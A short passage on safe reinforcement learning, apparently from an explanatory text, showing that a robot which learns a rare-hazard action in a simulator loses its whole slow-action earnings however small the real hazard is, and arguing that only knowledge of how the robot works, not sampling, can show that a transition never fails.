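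For example, suppose the robot without repair has a third action that earns 0.6 per step. The action has no hazard in the simulator, so the robot learns to use it all the time, but the real hazard is one in a million. Each use therefore lowers the best attainable average by half a millionth, since a failure loses 0.5 per step forever. The robot takes the action a million times on average before it fails, so the total loss is 0.5, which is everything it could have earned by going slow. If the real hazard is one in a billion, each use lowers the average by a thousandth as much, but the robot takes the action a billion times on average before it fails, so the total loss is still 0.5.

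Errors in the simulator's probabilities don't matter if it includes every transition that is possible in reality and the policy avoids every action that could lead to F. Yu and Heidt's transition graph contains this information, as do Castellano and colleagues' marks once they are complete. A robot that always goes slow then never enters F. But no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible, so the claim that the slow action never fails has to come from knowledge of how the robot works.
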